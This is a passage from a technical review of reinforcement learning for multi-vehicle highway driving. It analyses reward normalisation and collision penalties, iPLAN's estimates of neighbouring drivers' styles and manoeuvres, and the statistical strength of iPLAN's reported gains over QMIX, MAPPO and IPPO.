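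The QMIX row in the published results doesn't fit either scale. Its return of 54.29 over 46.01 steps is 1.18 per step, above the normalised maximum of 1. At QMIX's average speed, a return of about 35 to 38 would be plausible. Perhaps the return or the step count is wrong, or the two come from different drives. A row for a hybrid of iPLAN and MAPPO also exceeds the limit, but only by 0.02, possibly because the survival time leaves out the crash step.

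Normalisation also affects how we should interpret MAPPO's crashes. If the vehicles had trained on raw rewards, MAPPO would have optimised the reward well, and the reward itself would be at fault. On normalised rewards, its vehicles earned much less than slower vehicles did, so training failed to find a better policy. Wu and colleagues argue that aggressive policies favour the speed reward, crash more, and earn less in the long run, which holds only on the normalised scale.

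Even so, the normalised reward is higher for fast driving if the vehicle doesn't crash. A vehicle that survived all 90 steps would earn about 83 at MAPPO's speed and 64 at iPLAN's. Slow driving earned more only because none of the methods learned to drive fast without crashing.

### Most of the cost is the rest of the drive

Suppose a vehicle drives at iPLAN's average speed, earning a reward of 0.71 per step, and crashes in the first step of a drive it would otherwise have completed. The collision penalty reduces its reward for that step by 0.67. The vehicle also loses the rewards from the other 89 steps, which total about 42 with a discount factor of 0.99. The explicit penalty is less than 2 per cent of the total loss.

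Deleting the collision term and keeping the rest of the formula would therefore hardly change the comparison between the two policies. MAPPO's normalised return would rise by about 0.6 and iPLAN's by about 0.2. Vehicles learn to avoid collisions mainly because a collision ends the episode and, with it, any future reward. They would avoid anything else that ended the episode just as much.

This means that a vehicle loses less future reward the later it crashes. With ten steps left, the same vehicle would lose about 6.7, and in the last step it would lose none. On a real road, a crash at the end of a journey is as bad as one at the beginning. The vehicles' observations don't include the time, but they do include each vehicle's own absolute position, which roughly indicates how far into the drive it is.

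The discount factor matters for the same reason, since it determines how much the future rewards lost in a crash count. With normalised rewards, the slow policy still scores higher at a discount factor of 0.99, by roughly 38 to 32. The two are about equal at 0.975, and the fast policy scores higher at 0.9, by about 9 to 7. These figures are approximate because they assume that every vehicle drives for exactly its policy's mean survival time. Changing the discount factor can thus reverse the preference between fast and slow driving, even if the collision penalty stays the same.

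### How much crashing is acceptable?

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose checking a driving reward by comparing the return of a drive that goes well until a crash halfway to the destination with the return of a vehicle that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked vehicle, but seven of the nine published reward functions they could evaluate gave the crash a higher return.

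Their second check asks how often a vehicle may crash before its reward makes staying parked the better option. It looks for the probability *p* of a successful drive at which

$$G_{parked}=p\,G_{success}+(1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

where *G* is the undiscounted return. None of the nine functions required a vehicle to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest one would have preferred driving to parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a driver.

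The same checks apply to the highway reward. Over 90 steps, ignoring the lane reward, a vehicle that drives at 30 m/s and crashes halfway gets a return of 17 on the raw scale, while one that stands still gets 0, so the reward fails the first check badly. On the normalised scale, crashing halfway returns 41 and standing still returns 60 if nobody hits the vehicle, so the reward passes.

It then fails the second check. A successful fast drive returns 84, so driving at 30 m/s is better than standing still once 44 per cent of drives succeed. If each step lasts one second, a full drive covers 2.7 kilometres, and that success rate means one crash every 3.5 kilometres.

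This is a minimum, and training can push a policy well beyond it, because fewer crashes at the same speed always mean a higher return. But a policy can also earn a higher return by driving faster, even if it then crashes far more often than any road authority would accept.

### Charging for danger before the crash

A collision penalty arrives only after the actions that led to the crash. A vehicle may make a bad lane change, brake too little for three seconds and then crash, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of those actions caused the crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists such sparse rewards among the persistent challenges in the roughly 100 papers it covers, all on single vehicles in the CARLA simulator.

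One remedy is to penalise dangerous situations as well as crashes. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, do this for highway driving. They argue that a reward with only a speed term and a collision term either lets a vehicle explore badly until it crashes or makes it overly cautious. Their safety reward also includes penalties based on time to collision (TTC), the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. For each relevant neighbour, the penalty has the form

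$$-\frac{c_1}{\mathrm{TTC}}-\frac{c_2}{d}$$

where *d* is the distance and the constants set the weights. The relevant neighbours are the car ahead, the car ahead in the target lane during a lane change, and the cars alongside. The nearest vehicle of all adds a further distance penalty.

A vehicle 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 4 seconds, so the first term is a quarter of *c*₁. Three seconds later the gap is 10 metres, the TTC is 1 second and the term has quadrupled. Choosing "slower" at any point would reduce the penalty almost at once, without a crash taking place.

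The distance term covers a case that TTC misses. A vehicle following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, because the gap isn't closing, yet it would have too little time to react if the leader braked. Some designers cover this case with headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed. At 25 m/s, a 5-metre gap is a headway of 0.2 seconds.

These penalties bring back the problem with negative rewards. Shu and colleagues scale their total reward to between −1 and 1, so a vehicle surrounded by traffic could lose reward step after step, and crashing would end the losses. Whether crashing ever becomes the better option depends on the constants. Their reward also includes a bonus for changing lanes, which becomes a deduction if the vehicle changes lanes too often. IDM drivers seldom run into a car that stays in its lane, so among them the bonus would reward one of the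 riskier things a vehicle can do. Shu and colleagues combine the reward with a separate safety controller and a language model that chooses the actions, so we can't tell from the complete system's success rates how much the TTC terms contribute.

Researchers also disagree about whether to reward good driving habits or only good outcomes. The Farama Foundation deliberately leaves following distance out of highway-env's reward because it thinks a vehicle should discover that keeping a safe gap helps when the car ahead could brake at any time. Knox and colleagues are wary of rewarding habits in place of outcomes, since good habits have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a vehicle from moving away from an erratic driver. They judge that 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed rewarded habits in this way. Of the eight such papers they examined closely, none explicitly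 separated these extra rewards from the true goal or discussed any guarantee that they wouldn't harm learning, and only one discussed their undesirable consequences.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested this directly, although with one learning vehicle at city intersections and a top speed of 6 m/s. They trained the vehicle on three versions of a reward. The simplest covered progress and traffic rules, the second added driving style and comfort, and the full version added a penalty for risk. For crossing traffic, that penalty starts when the TTC falls below 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. For a car ahead, it depends on a worst case in which the leader brakes hard while the learning vehicle accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. The formula requires a gap of about 7 metres when both cars travel at 6 m/s. At 25 m/s it would require about 58 metres, somewhat more than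 the desired gap of about 48 metres for iPLAN's normal drivers at that speed.

| Outcome (% of drives) | Without risk penalty | With risk penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, half-density traffic | 35.5 | 19.6 |
| Left the road, half-density traffic | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Success, half-density traffic | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| Collision, full-density traffic | 62.7 | 38.8 |
| Left the road, full-density traffic | 0.0 | 12.8 |
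| Success, full-density traffic | 36.3 | 48.4 |

The risk penalty cut collisions by 38 to 45 per cent with little change in average speed, which rose slightly in lighter traffic and fell slightly in dense traffic. But around half of this reduction was offset by more drives ending off the road, even though the penalty for leaving the road was at least as large as the penalty for the worst collision. This looks more like the side effect that Knox and colleagues warn about than the necessary trade-off that Abouelazm and colleagues describe. The risk penalty gives the vehicle a reason to keep its distance from other cars, and it seems to do so sometimes by steering off the road.

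The highway experiments might not show the same effect. Their vehicles choose lanes rather than steering angles, and in the leftmost lane "lane left" does nothing. A vehicle there would more likely avoid the penalty by staying farther behind other vehicles.

### Charging more for harder impacts

Abouelazm and colleagues also replace the fixed collision penalty with one that grows with speed:

$$R_{collision}=-\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{max}}\right)$$

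Here *v* is the vehicle's own speed at impact. The penalty for a collision at top speed is twice that for one at a standstill, so a vehicle that can no longer avoid a crash still has an incentive to brake, which a fixed penalty wouldn't provide. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling the penalty with speed, though the idea is appealing.

On a highway, the formula would need to use the speed at which the two cars approach each other, which is a much better guide to the damage than a car's own speed. Two cars travelling at 30 and 29 m/s may barely scratch each other, yet the faster one would receive the full penalty if 30 m/s were the maximum. A stationary vehicle hit by an aggressive driver at 38 m/s would receive the minimum penalty.

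### Why not just make the penalty larger?

A larger collision penalty would discourage crashes more strongly, but a penalty large enough to rank iPLAN's slow policy above MAPPO's fast one in chaotic traffic would also rank a parked vehicle above both. On the raw scale, the penalty would have to rise from 1 to about 21 before iPLAN's return exceeded MAPPO's. Both policies would then have a return of about −2, compared with 0 for a parked vehicle.

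Knox and colleagues discuss the main argument against strict penalties, which is that a vehicle that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never get the practice it needs to improve. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

With highway-env's normalisation on, a larger penalty does something less obvious. The code uses the collision penalty as the bottom of the range that it maps to 0 to 1. With a penalty of *b*, the formula becomes

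$$r'=\frac{r+b}{b+0.5}$$

Adjusting the collision penalty *b* mostly changes how much speed matters relative to staying on the road. Raising *b* from 1 to 10 increases the deduction for a crash only from 0.67 to 0.95. The reward for surviving a step at 20 m/s rises by the same amount, from 0.67 to 0.95, while the full bonus for speed shrinks from 0.27 to 0.04. At *b* = 10, the fast policy would need to survive 97 per cent as long as the slow policy to earn more reward. A penalty of about a third would make MAPPO and iPLAN score equally.

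A designer can treat safety as a separate constraint instead of choosing a weight for it. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env* does this in its overtaking task for two-way roads.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tests larger penalties on a simulated robot arm. The arm has to reach a target past two pillars that it can't see. The pillars' usual positions never change, so the arm can learn them by trial and error. But the pillars drift by up to 15 millimetres, and they may be thicker in the tests than in training. The arm loses 0.05 reward for each step, which encourages short paths, and another 0.2 for each step inside a pillar.

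Hao trained ten policies with a collision penalty of 5 and ten with a penalty of 10, which are 25 and 50 times the original. Thirty policies trained with the original penalty, and thirty more trained with an added penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar. A safe success means reaching the target without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Closest approach in mm | Safe successes, pillars as in training (%) | Safe successes, thickest pillars (%) |
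|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty, 0.2 | 9.6 | 92.5 | 9.5 |
| Penalty of 5 | 9.9 | 94.8 | 8.8 |
| Penalty of 10 | 17.3 | 90.2 | 18.0 |
| Original plus proximity penalty | 47.9 | 94.3 | 89.4 |

The 25-fold penalty changed almost nothing. The 50-fold penalty taught the arm to avoid pillars of the size it met in training, reducing collisions with them from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent. With the thickest pillars, however, only two of the ten policies succeeded safely at least half the time. All thirty policies with the proximity penalty did, though their paths were about 19 per cent longer.

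These numbers are not a forecast for highways. A collision in Hao's main experiment doesn't end the episode, so the arm never loses its future rewards, which make up most of what a vehicle loses in a crash on the highway. In preliminary runs where collisions did end the episode, policies without the proximity penalty ended up colliding every time they drove the arm towards the target. Hao regards this as a failure to learn. A likely reason is the one the Farama Foundation gives for forbidding negative rewards, which is that an agent can lose less by ending the episode early. Failing to reach the target for 100 steps lowers the total reward by at least 5, while a collision lowers it by 0.2 and prevents further losses.

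The result about margins probably carries over better. A collision penalty is the same at any distance short of contact, so a policy gains from a wider margin only if something unpredictable might close the gap. Hao's pillars drifted by at most 15 millimetres, and the policies without a proximity penalty kept margins of roughly that size. So the Farama Foundation is right that safe distances can emerge from uncertainty without a direct reward, but they will be only large enough to absorb the surprises met in training. Training among IDM drivers exposes a vehicle to leaders who brake, but not to a distracted driver who brakes far too late.

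## How can a vehicle infer how its neighbours drive?

A controlled vehicle in Heterogeneous Highway observes its neighbours' positions and velocities, but not their driving styles. In Wu and colleagues' iPLAN, each vehicle uses these observations to keep two estimates for every neighbour. The first, called the behavioural incentive, changes slowly and should capture how that driver generally behaves. The second, called the instant incentive, can change completely from one step to the next and should capture what the driver is about to do.

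### The style estimate

The style estimate is a list of eight numbers, all zero at the start of the drive. At every step, a network called the encoder processes the last ten observations of the neighbour, together with the current estimate, and proposes eight new numbers. The encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one observation to the next, so its output depends on the order of events. The vehicle then moves its estimate part of the way towards the proposal:

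$$\hat\beta^{\,t}=\eta\,\mathcal{E}\left(h^{t},\hat\beta^{\,t-1}\right)+(1-\eta)\,\hat\beta^{\,t-1}$$

Here β̂ is the estimate, *h* the ten-step history and ℰ the encoder. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves in one step. Wu and colleagues don't state the value they used. They reason that a driver's character is fairly stable, so one hard brake shouldn't overturn the estimate, and that smoother estimates make the policy more stable.

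To train the encoder, they add a second recurrent network, the decoder, which takes the history and the estimate and predicts the neighbour's next ten states. The training error is

$$J_\beta=\frac{1}{N\,t_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\lVert \mathcal{D}\left(h_j^{t},\hat\beta_j^{\,t}\right)-h_j^{\,t+t_h}\right\rVert_1$$

where *j* runs over the *N* neighbours, *t*ₕ is ten steps and 𝒟 is the decoder. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual states. Training adjusts both networks to make this error smaller. Nobody has to label anything, because the simulator provides the right answers ten steps later.

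### The manoeuvre estimate

What a driver does next also depends on the surrounding cars. An aggressive driver keeps going straight on an empty road but looks for a way past a slow car. The manoeuvre estimate therefore starts with a graph attention network, which treats each vehicle as a point and calculates a weight for each pair. The network then describes each vehicle by a weighted combination of the information about the others. A car directly ahead of the neighbour can get a large weight, while one three lanes away can get almost none.

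The graph attention network takes the current observations and the style estimates. A recurrent layer combines its output with the previous manoeuvre estimates, and another recurrent network uses the result to predict the trajectories of all neighbours over the next five steps. This second network predicts one step at a time, starting each step from its previous prediction. The training error is again the L1 difference between the predicted and actual trajectories.

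The controller that chooses the action is an ordinary PPO policy, but with a longer input:

$$\hat\zeta^{\,t}=\phi\left(o^{t},\hat\beta^{\,t},\hat\zeta^{\,t-1}\right),\qquad a^{t}\sim\pi\left(\,\cdot\mid o^{t},\hat\beta^{\,t},\hat\zeta^{\,t}\right)$$

Here *o* is the current observation, ζ̂ the manoeuvre estimates, φ the network that produces them, and π the policy from which the vehicle draws its action *a*. In Wu and colleagues' published training procedure, the reward adjusts only the policy and its critic, while the prediction errors adjust the two estimators. The estimators therefore learn to predict traffic in general. A two-metre error counts equally whether the neighbour is 90 metres away or alongside, although only the nearby car is likely to matter for the next decision.

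### A fast car comes up from behind

The controlled vehicle is again travelling at 22 m/s when an aggressive driver appears 100 metres behind it at 38 m/s, this time in the lane to its left. Suppose η is 0.2, each step lasts one second, and the encoder proposes a value of 1 for one of the eight numbers at every step. Over the first four steps, that number rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, while the gap shrinks from 100 metres to 84, 68 and 52.

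At the fourth step, a slower car moves into the left lane in front of the fast one, whose driver has to brake or change lanes. The style estimate continues to rise. The manoeuvre estimate can change at once, because it uses the positions of all the cars and no coefficient slows its updates. If training has gone well, the five-step prediction includes braking or a lane change, and the policy gives "lane left" a lower probability.

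If nothing slows the fast car, it crosses the vehicle's 200-metre observation range in about 12 seconds. By the time the vehicle has observed it ten times, the car is 44 metres ahead. A normal driver travelling at 24 m/s would need 100 seconds to cross the same range, which is longer than the whole drive. The vehicle therefore has the most time to refine its style estimates for the drivers who pose the least danger.

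### Does the estimate mean "aggressive"?

The training does not guarantee that the estimate captures a neighbour's temperament. Its eight numbers can encode anything that helps the decoder predict positions and velocities, including the speed of the lane or the length of the queue ahead. The decoder also receives the ten-step history directly, so it could predict well while making little use of the estimate. Since each controlled vehicle trains its own encoder, two vehicles may produce quite different numbers for the same neighbour.

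Wu and colleagues say that the style estimate can distinguish aggressive from conservative drivers, but they report no direct test. A test would be easy to run because the simulator stores every background driver's style. A researcher could train a simple classifier to recover the style from the eight numbers and check it on new drives. It would have to beat a classifier that uses only the neighbour's current speed, which on an open road is often enough to identify aggressive drivers because they prefer to travel much faster than everyone else. Normal and conservative drivers are harder to tell apart because they have the same default speeds.

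iPLAN's other test environment also suggests that "style" is too narrow a name. There, three simple agents in a square each try to reach one of three landmarks without colliding. Returns varied less with the style estimate than without it, yet these agents have no temperament. They differ in size and acceleration.

### What each estimate contributes

To measure how much each estimate contributes, Wu and colleagues removed one at a time. Removing both leaves IPPO. They tested each version on 64 drives with five controlled vehicles each, or 320 vehicles in all. Success means not having crashed by the end of the episode. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

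| Estimates in use | Success, mild traffic (%) | Success, chaotic traffic (%) | Speed, chaotic traffic (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and manoeuvre (iPLAN) | 68.44 ± 5.86 | 67.81 ± 5.91 | 21.61 |
| Manoeuvre only | 68.44 ± 6.64 | 61.88 ± 6.41 | 20.91 |
| Style only | 45.63 ± 6.33 | 35.31 ± 5.66 | 21.65 |
| Neither (IPPO) | 49.06 ± 7.35 | 42.50 ± 7.12 | 22.28 |

Adding the manoeuvre estimate to IPPO raises success by 19.4 percentage points in both kinds of traffic. Slower driving doesn't explain the benefit, because in chaotic traffic, vehicles with only the style estimate drove at nearly the same speed as those with both estimates, but only about half as many avoided a crash.

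It is less clear why the manoeuvre estimate helps. Removing it also removes the graph attention network, which gives the controller a description of how the surrounding vehicles relate to one another. That description might be useful even if the network were not trained to predict trajectories. Keeping the network but training it on the reward alone would test this, but none of the ablations does so.

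The evidence for the style estimate is weak. In mild traffic, success is the same with and without it. In chaotic traffic, the difference is 5.9 points, or 19 vehicles out of 320, and the published margins imply a confidence interval of roughly −3 to 15 points. Wu and colleagues greatly overstate this result when they write that it "clearly indicates" that vehicles need the style estimate in chaotic traffic. Used alone, the style estimate is associated with slightly lower success than IPPO in both mixes, although chance could also explain that.

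The other measures are inconclusive. Adding the style estimate to the manoeuvre estimate lengthened survival by five steps in chaotic traffic but shortened it by five in mild traffic. The vehicles drove 0.7 to 0.9 m/s faster with it in both mixes. The style estimate may let them drive a little faster at similar risk, or it may add little because they can already identify most aggressive drivers from the velocity column.

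### Soft updates and shared weights

Wu and colleagues compared the gradual update with a "hard" one that replaces the style estimate only every ten steps. Their reward curves show that the two versions performed similarly in mild traffic and that the gradual update did better in chaotic traffic. However, the hard version not only removes the smoothing but also leaves the estimate out of date for up to ten steps, during which a fast car can come into view and overtake. Updating at every step with η = 1 would have tested the effect of smoothing alone.

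They also tried letting the five vehicles share the weights of their estimators, which would pool the vehicles' experience. The average return was 52.9 with sharing and 56.5 without, and they conclude that sharing degrades performance. But their p-value is 0.195, so a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in five even if sharing made no difference. The test used 32 drives and one random seed, so it doesn't show that sharing is harmless either.

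Changing the error measure from the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which gives more weight to the largest errors, lowered the average return from 53.3 to 48.2. This test also used only one seed and 32 drives, and the published standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.06.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge several broader limitations. A real vehicle would have to extract positions and velocities from camera images, and a wrong reconstruction could be dangerous. iPLAN's vehicles may also fail when they encounter a kind of driving that was absent from training. To address this, the researchers suggest pre-training a behaviour model on recordings of varied driving and letting each vehicle fine-tune it. In simpler traffic, one estimate may be enough. The method also has no theoretical guarantee that it is safe or that training will converge.

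### Naming the styles in advance

Most later methods define in advance what the vehicle should infer. In *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use recordings of a Californian freeway to describe each driver by the average, maximum and standard deviation of speed and acceleration. They then use a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers into three groups, which they name aggressive, normal and conservative, and train a small network to assign new drivers to these groups.

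The label feeds into a score for how likely the driver behind the gap is to cooperate:

$$c=\alpha\,c_{intr}+(1-\alpha)\,c_{inter}$$

The intrinsic score *c*ᵢₙₜᵣ depends on the style label and the vehicle's own motion, and the interactive score *c*ᵢₙₜₑᵣ depends on distances and relative speeds. A small network sets the weight α for each situation. Conservative drivers receive higher scores than aggressive ones, as expected. But the recordings contain no measure of cooperation, so the score, like iPLAN's estimate, is whatever helps the network with its task, which here is predicting whether the recorded driver changed lanes.

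The style label seems to matter very little for that prediction. In the ablation, accuracy is 95.09 per cent in one version and 94.71 per cent in the other, a difference of about four cases in the validation set. It is unclear which version uses the label, because the table's heading contradicts the accompanying text.

Style looks more useful for carrying out the lane change. Qiu and colleagues predict the path of the car behind using a separate reward for each driving style, and a planner steers around that prediction. The planner completed 86.83 per cent of lane changes when the predictions accounted for style, 83.75 per cent when they did not, and 78.12 per cent when IDM made them. Even if the test used all 307 lane changes in their data, accounting for style would add only about nine completed lane changes. In the example they describe in detail, the surrounding cars replay their recorded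 paths, so the driver behind cannot respond by making room or closing the gap. Such a test can show whether the prediction was accurate, but not whether the vehicle correctly judged the other driver's willingness to cooperate.

They acknowledge that three categories are coarse and that their model leaves out responses such as yielding or accelerating. The categories may also mix driving style with traffic conditions, since anyone in a queue has a low average speed.

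Two papers on model predictive control, in which a vehicle repeatedly plans several steps ahead with a model of the traffic, define other drivers as cautious or aggressive by how they respond to the vehicle. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), each driver has a hidden parameter that sets their type, and cautious drivers yield when the vehicle comes close, while aggressive ones don't. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a cautious driver slows down and opens a gap, while an aggressive one speeds up to close it.

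A parameter like this has a clear meaning, and a vehicle can update its belief about the parameter using Bayes' rule. If the vehicle starts with even odds and the other car then brakes in a way that is four times as likely for a cautious driver as for the other type, the probability of "cautious" rises to 80 per cent. The drawback is that the vehicle will interpret every driver as one of the two types, even a distracted driver who is neither.

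### Predicting the manoeuvre

Predictions of manoeuvres can be checked a few seconds later. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, train an attention network to predict whether each neighbour in a simulated city will turn left, turn right or go straight. It is right 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the best of five other methods. Of the several history lengths they tried, four seconds worked best, which is 40 observations at ten per second. If iPLAN's steps last one second, its history covers more than twice the time with a quarter of the observations.

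The classifications become part of the input to a learned controller. When Wang and colleagues removed the attention and intention modules together, the shortest headway fell from 1.133 to 1.002 seconds, and the average speed fell from 15.4 to 14.9 m/s. The full system kept a longer gap while driving faster, which is a better result than iPLAN's, where safety mostly coincided with low speed. But the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted intentions, and it used only one random seed.

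Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, give their controller distances predicted one and two seconds into the future. IDM first predicts how the vehicles ahead will move over those two seconds, and a generative network trained on real trajectories corrects the prediction. An engineer can compare the predicted distances with what happened, which is impossible with iPLAN's eight hidden numbers. However, the trajectory predictions cover only the vehicles in front, so on iPLAN's highway they would miss the aggressive driver coming up from behind.

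Predicting two seconds ahead is also easier than predicting five steps ahead, as iPLAN does. An acceleration error of 1 m/s² puts a car's predicted position off by 2 metres after two seconds and 12.5 metres after five.

### Sending intentions instead of inferring them

Vehicles that can communicate can share their plans instead of guessing them. *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) lets controlled vehicles exchange messages in a modified highway-env. Each vehicle first broadcasts a summary of its observation and the probabilities it last assigned to its possible actions. It then predicts its own next observations, applies its policy to them, and broadcasts the resulting action probabilities. A graph attention network combines the incoming messages, and a scheduler selects which vehicles need to communicate with each other.

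With IntNet, all four controlled vehicles arrived in 97.1 per cent of drives on a four-lane highway shared with four simulated human drivers, compared with 62.6 per cent without communication. MAGIC, an earlier method whose vehicles share what they observe but not what they intend, reached 77.6 per cent. IntNet's advantage was greatest in lane merging, where it reached 93.2 per cent, compared with 66.1 for MAGIC and 10.3 without communication. Parada and colleagues also tested predictions from one to six steps ahead. Two steps worked best, and longer predictions made the results worse and more variable.

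These percentages aren't comparable with iPLAN's success rates. IntNet's measure is stricter, because one crash makes the whole drive a failure. If crashes were independent, a success rate of 62.6 per cent of drives would mean that about 89 per cent of individual vehicles arrived, well above iPLAN's 68 per cent. But IntNet's drives last 40 steps and involve eight vehicles, while iPLAN's last 90 steps and involve 55.

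Communication also works only between vehicles that have the equipment and run compatible software. The simulated human drivers in IntNet send no messages. Parada and colleagues leave delays and lost messages to future work. On iPLAN's highway, a controlled vehicle could receive messages from at most four of the 54 other vehicles, none of them an aggressive background driver.

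## Do vehicles crash less when they are trained together or separately?

Wu and colleagues compared iPLAN and IPPO, whose vehicles learn separately, with QMIX and MAPPO, which use centralised training. Each row of the table covers 320 vehicles in 64 test drives and includes 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Traffic | Method | Speed (m/s) | Survival time (steps) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
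| Mild | QMIX | 21.24 ± 0.09 | 75.98 ± 3.67 | 67.50 ± 6.34 |
| Mild | MAPPO | 27.85 ± 0.40 | 48.94 ± 3.11 | 32.81 ± 5.22 |
| Mild | IPPO | 22.63 ± 0.17 | 66.13 ± 4.13 | 49.06 ± 7.35 |
| Mild | iPLAN | 22.91 ± 0.15 | 70.56 ± 3.81 | 68.44 ± 5.86 |
| Chaotic | QMIX | 27.06 ± 0.47 | 39.38 ± 2.64 | 19.69 ± 3.72 |
| Chaotic | MAPPO | 29.46 ± 0.05 | 42.31 ± 2.43 | 16.25 ± 3.76 |
| Chaotic | IPPO | 22.28 ± 0.13 | 67.01 ± 3.64 | 42.50 ± 7.12 |
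| Chaotic | iPLAN | 21.61 ± 0.16 | 76.20 ± 3.33 | 67.81 ± 5.91 |

In chaotic traffic, both decentralised methods beat both centralised ones by a wide margin. This pattern did not hold in mild traffic, where 216 vehicles avoided a crash with QMIX, a centralised method, compared with 219 with iPLAN, a decentralised one. The QMIX vehicles also survived about five steps longer than the iPLAN vehicles, and QMIX did much better than IPPO, the other decentralised method.

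QMIX's success rate fell from 67.50 per cent in mild traffic to 19.69 per cent in chaotic traffic, while its average speed rose from 21 to 27 m/s. It seems to have learned to drive slowly in mild traffic and fast in chaotic traffic. Lower speeds also go with higher success rates in the rest of the table. The five rows with average speeds below 23 m/s have success rates of at least 42 per cent, while the three above 27 m/s have rates below 33 per cent. Much of the difference between centralised and decentralised training on this highway therefore depends on which methods learn to drive slowly.

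Wu and colleagues also trained iPLAN and MAPPO in chaotic traffic at twice the density. iPLAN's success rate was 50.63 per cent and MAPPO's was 18.13 per cent. iPLAN's average speed fell to 19.77 m/s, just below the speed at which the reward for driving faster begins. This comparison used a single random seed.

### Points and ratios in the abstract

According to iPLAN's abstract, the method has a "48.1% higher success rate" and an "80.6% longer survival time" than the centralised methods in chaotic traffic. The success figure is the difference in percentage points between iPLAN's rate of 67.81% and QMIX's 19.69%, which makes iPLAN's rate 244% higher in relative terms. The survival figure is a relative increase, apparently over MAPPO, since iPLAN's 76.20 steps is 80.1% longer than MAPPO's 42.31. Compared with QMIX, the increase would be 93.5%.

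The baselines are fair, because QMIX had the higher success rate of the two centralised methods and MAPPO the longer survival time. But readers would naturally assume that both percentages are the same kind of number, when the success figure is in percentage points and the survival figure is a relative change. The same is true of the comparison with IPPO, where the success rate was 25.3 percentage points higher and survival time was 13.7 per cent longer.

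### The case for training separately

Wu and colleagues argue that centralised methods do worse as traffic becomes more varied because the vehicles have no consensus to learn. They attribute QMIX's collapse to the difficulty of assigning credit among vehicles in such traffic. QMIX and MAPPO also did worse than the decentralised methods in their landmark task, where both had negative returns. Nobody assigns the landmarks in this task, so two agents may head for the same one.

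Cars on a real road belong to different owners and don't pursue a common reward, which is a good practical reason for each car to act on its own. It is a weaker reason to train them separately, because the cars need a central critic only during training.

The highway experiment can't show whether training together or separately reduces crashes, because the centralised methods also trained on the summed reward and the decentralised ones on individual rewards. At iPLAN's average speed, a vehicle earns a normalised reward of about 0.71 per step. After a crash, its own reward falls to zero and the five-vehicle sum falls from 3.55 to 2.84 per step. The loss is 0.71 either way, but the sum also changes with what the other four vehicles do. If the five rewards vary independently, the sum has five times the variance, so a vehicle needs roughly five times as many drives to detect the effect of its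 own lane change. A good critic can remove some but not all of this noise.

The noise probably hides delayed effects more than immediate ones. A vehicle is rewarded for speed immediately, but a crash may come several steps after a bad lane change, and the other vehicles' rewards add noise at each step. This could explain why the centralised methods tended towards fast driving. Training MAPPO on individual rewards and IPPO on the summed reward would test this explanation, but Wu and colleagues did neither.

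Wu and colleagues added iPLAN's two estimates of neighbours' driving to QMIX and MAPPO, using one seed and 32 test drives in chaotic traffic. MAPPO's success rate hardly changed, at 26.88 per cent without the estimates and 23.75 per cent with them. QMIX's rose from 38.13 to 54.38 per cent, still below iPLAN's 64.38 per cent. They write in one appendix that the estimates bring no improvement over plain QMIX, and in another that they do.

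In the same kind of traffic, plain QMIX had a success rate of 38.13 per cent in this test and 19.69 per cent in the main results. Training and testing QMIX again therefore changed its score by more than adding the estimates did. Because each version was trained only once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the estimates.

### How certain is iPLAN's lead?

Wu and colleagues also compared average returns in chaotic traffic at four points during training, with three seeds and 32 test drives per seed. The p-values in the last column are for iPLAN against IPPO.

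| Training steps | iPLAN | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 45.9 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 0.73 |
| 500,000 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 41.9 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.4 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 0.04 |
| 1,450,000 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 0.01 |

iPLAN significantly outperforms all the baselines in the last two rows of the table, but by the same test, IPPO was significantly better than iPLAN after 500,000 steps. The iPLAN paper nonetheless concludes that iPLAN outperforms all the baselines and that the results are statistically significant.

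The p-values are also too small. They match a test that treats all 96 drives per method as independent, but the 32 drives from one seed use the same trained policies, so a training run that happened to go well improves the results of all 32. The sample for comparing how well the methods train policies is three runs per method.

With three runs per method, iPLAN's final lead of 4.0 over IPPO would be significant only if the runs' average returns had a standard deviation below about 1.8. Testing each run on 32 drives alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.9, even if the policies are equally good. iPLAN's lead of 10.6 over MAPPO is much more reliable, because it would be significant even with a standard deviation of up to 4.7.

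The gap in success rates between iPLAN and IPPO is 25 percentage points in chaotic traffic, which is harder to dismiss than the gap in returns. But its confidence intervals also seem to reflect differences between drives rather than between training runs, so they are probably too narrow.

### When a central critic helps

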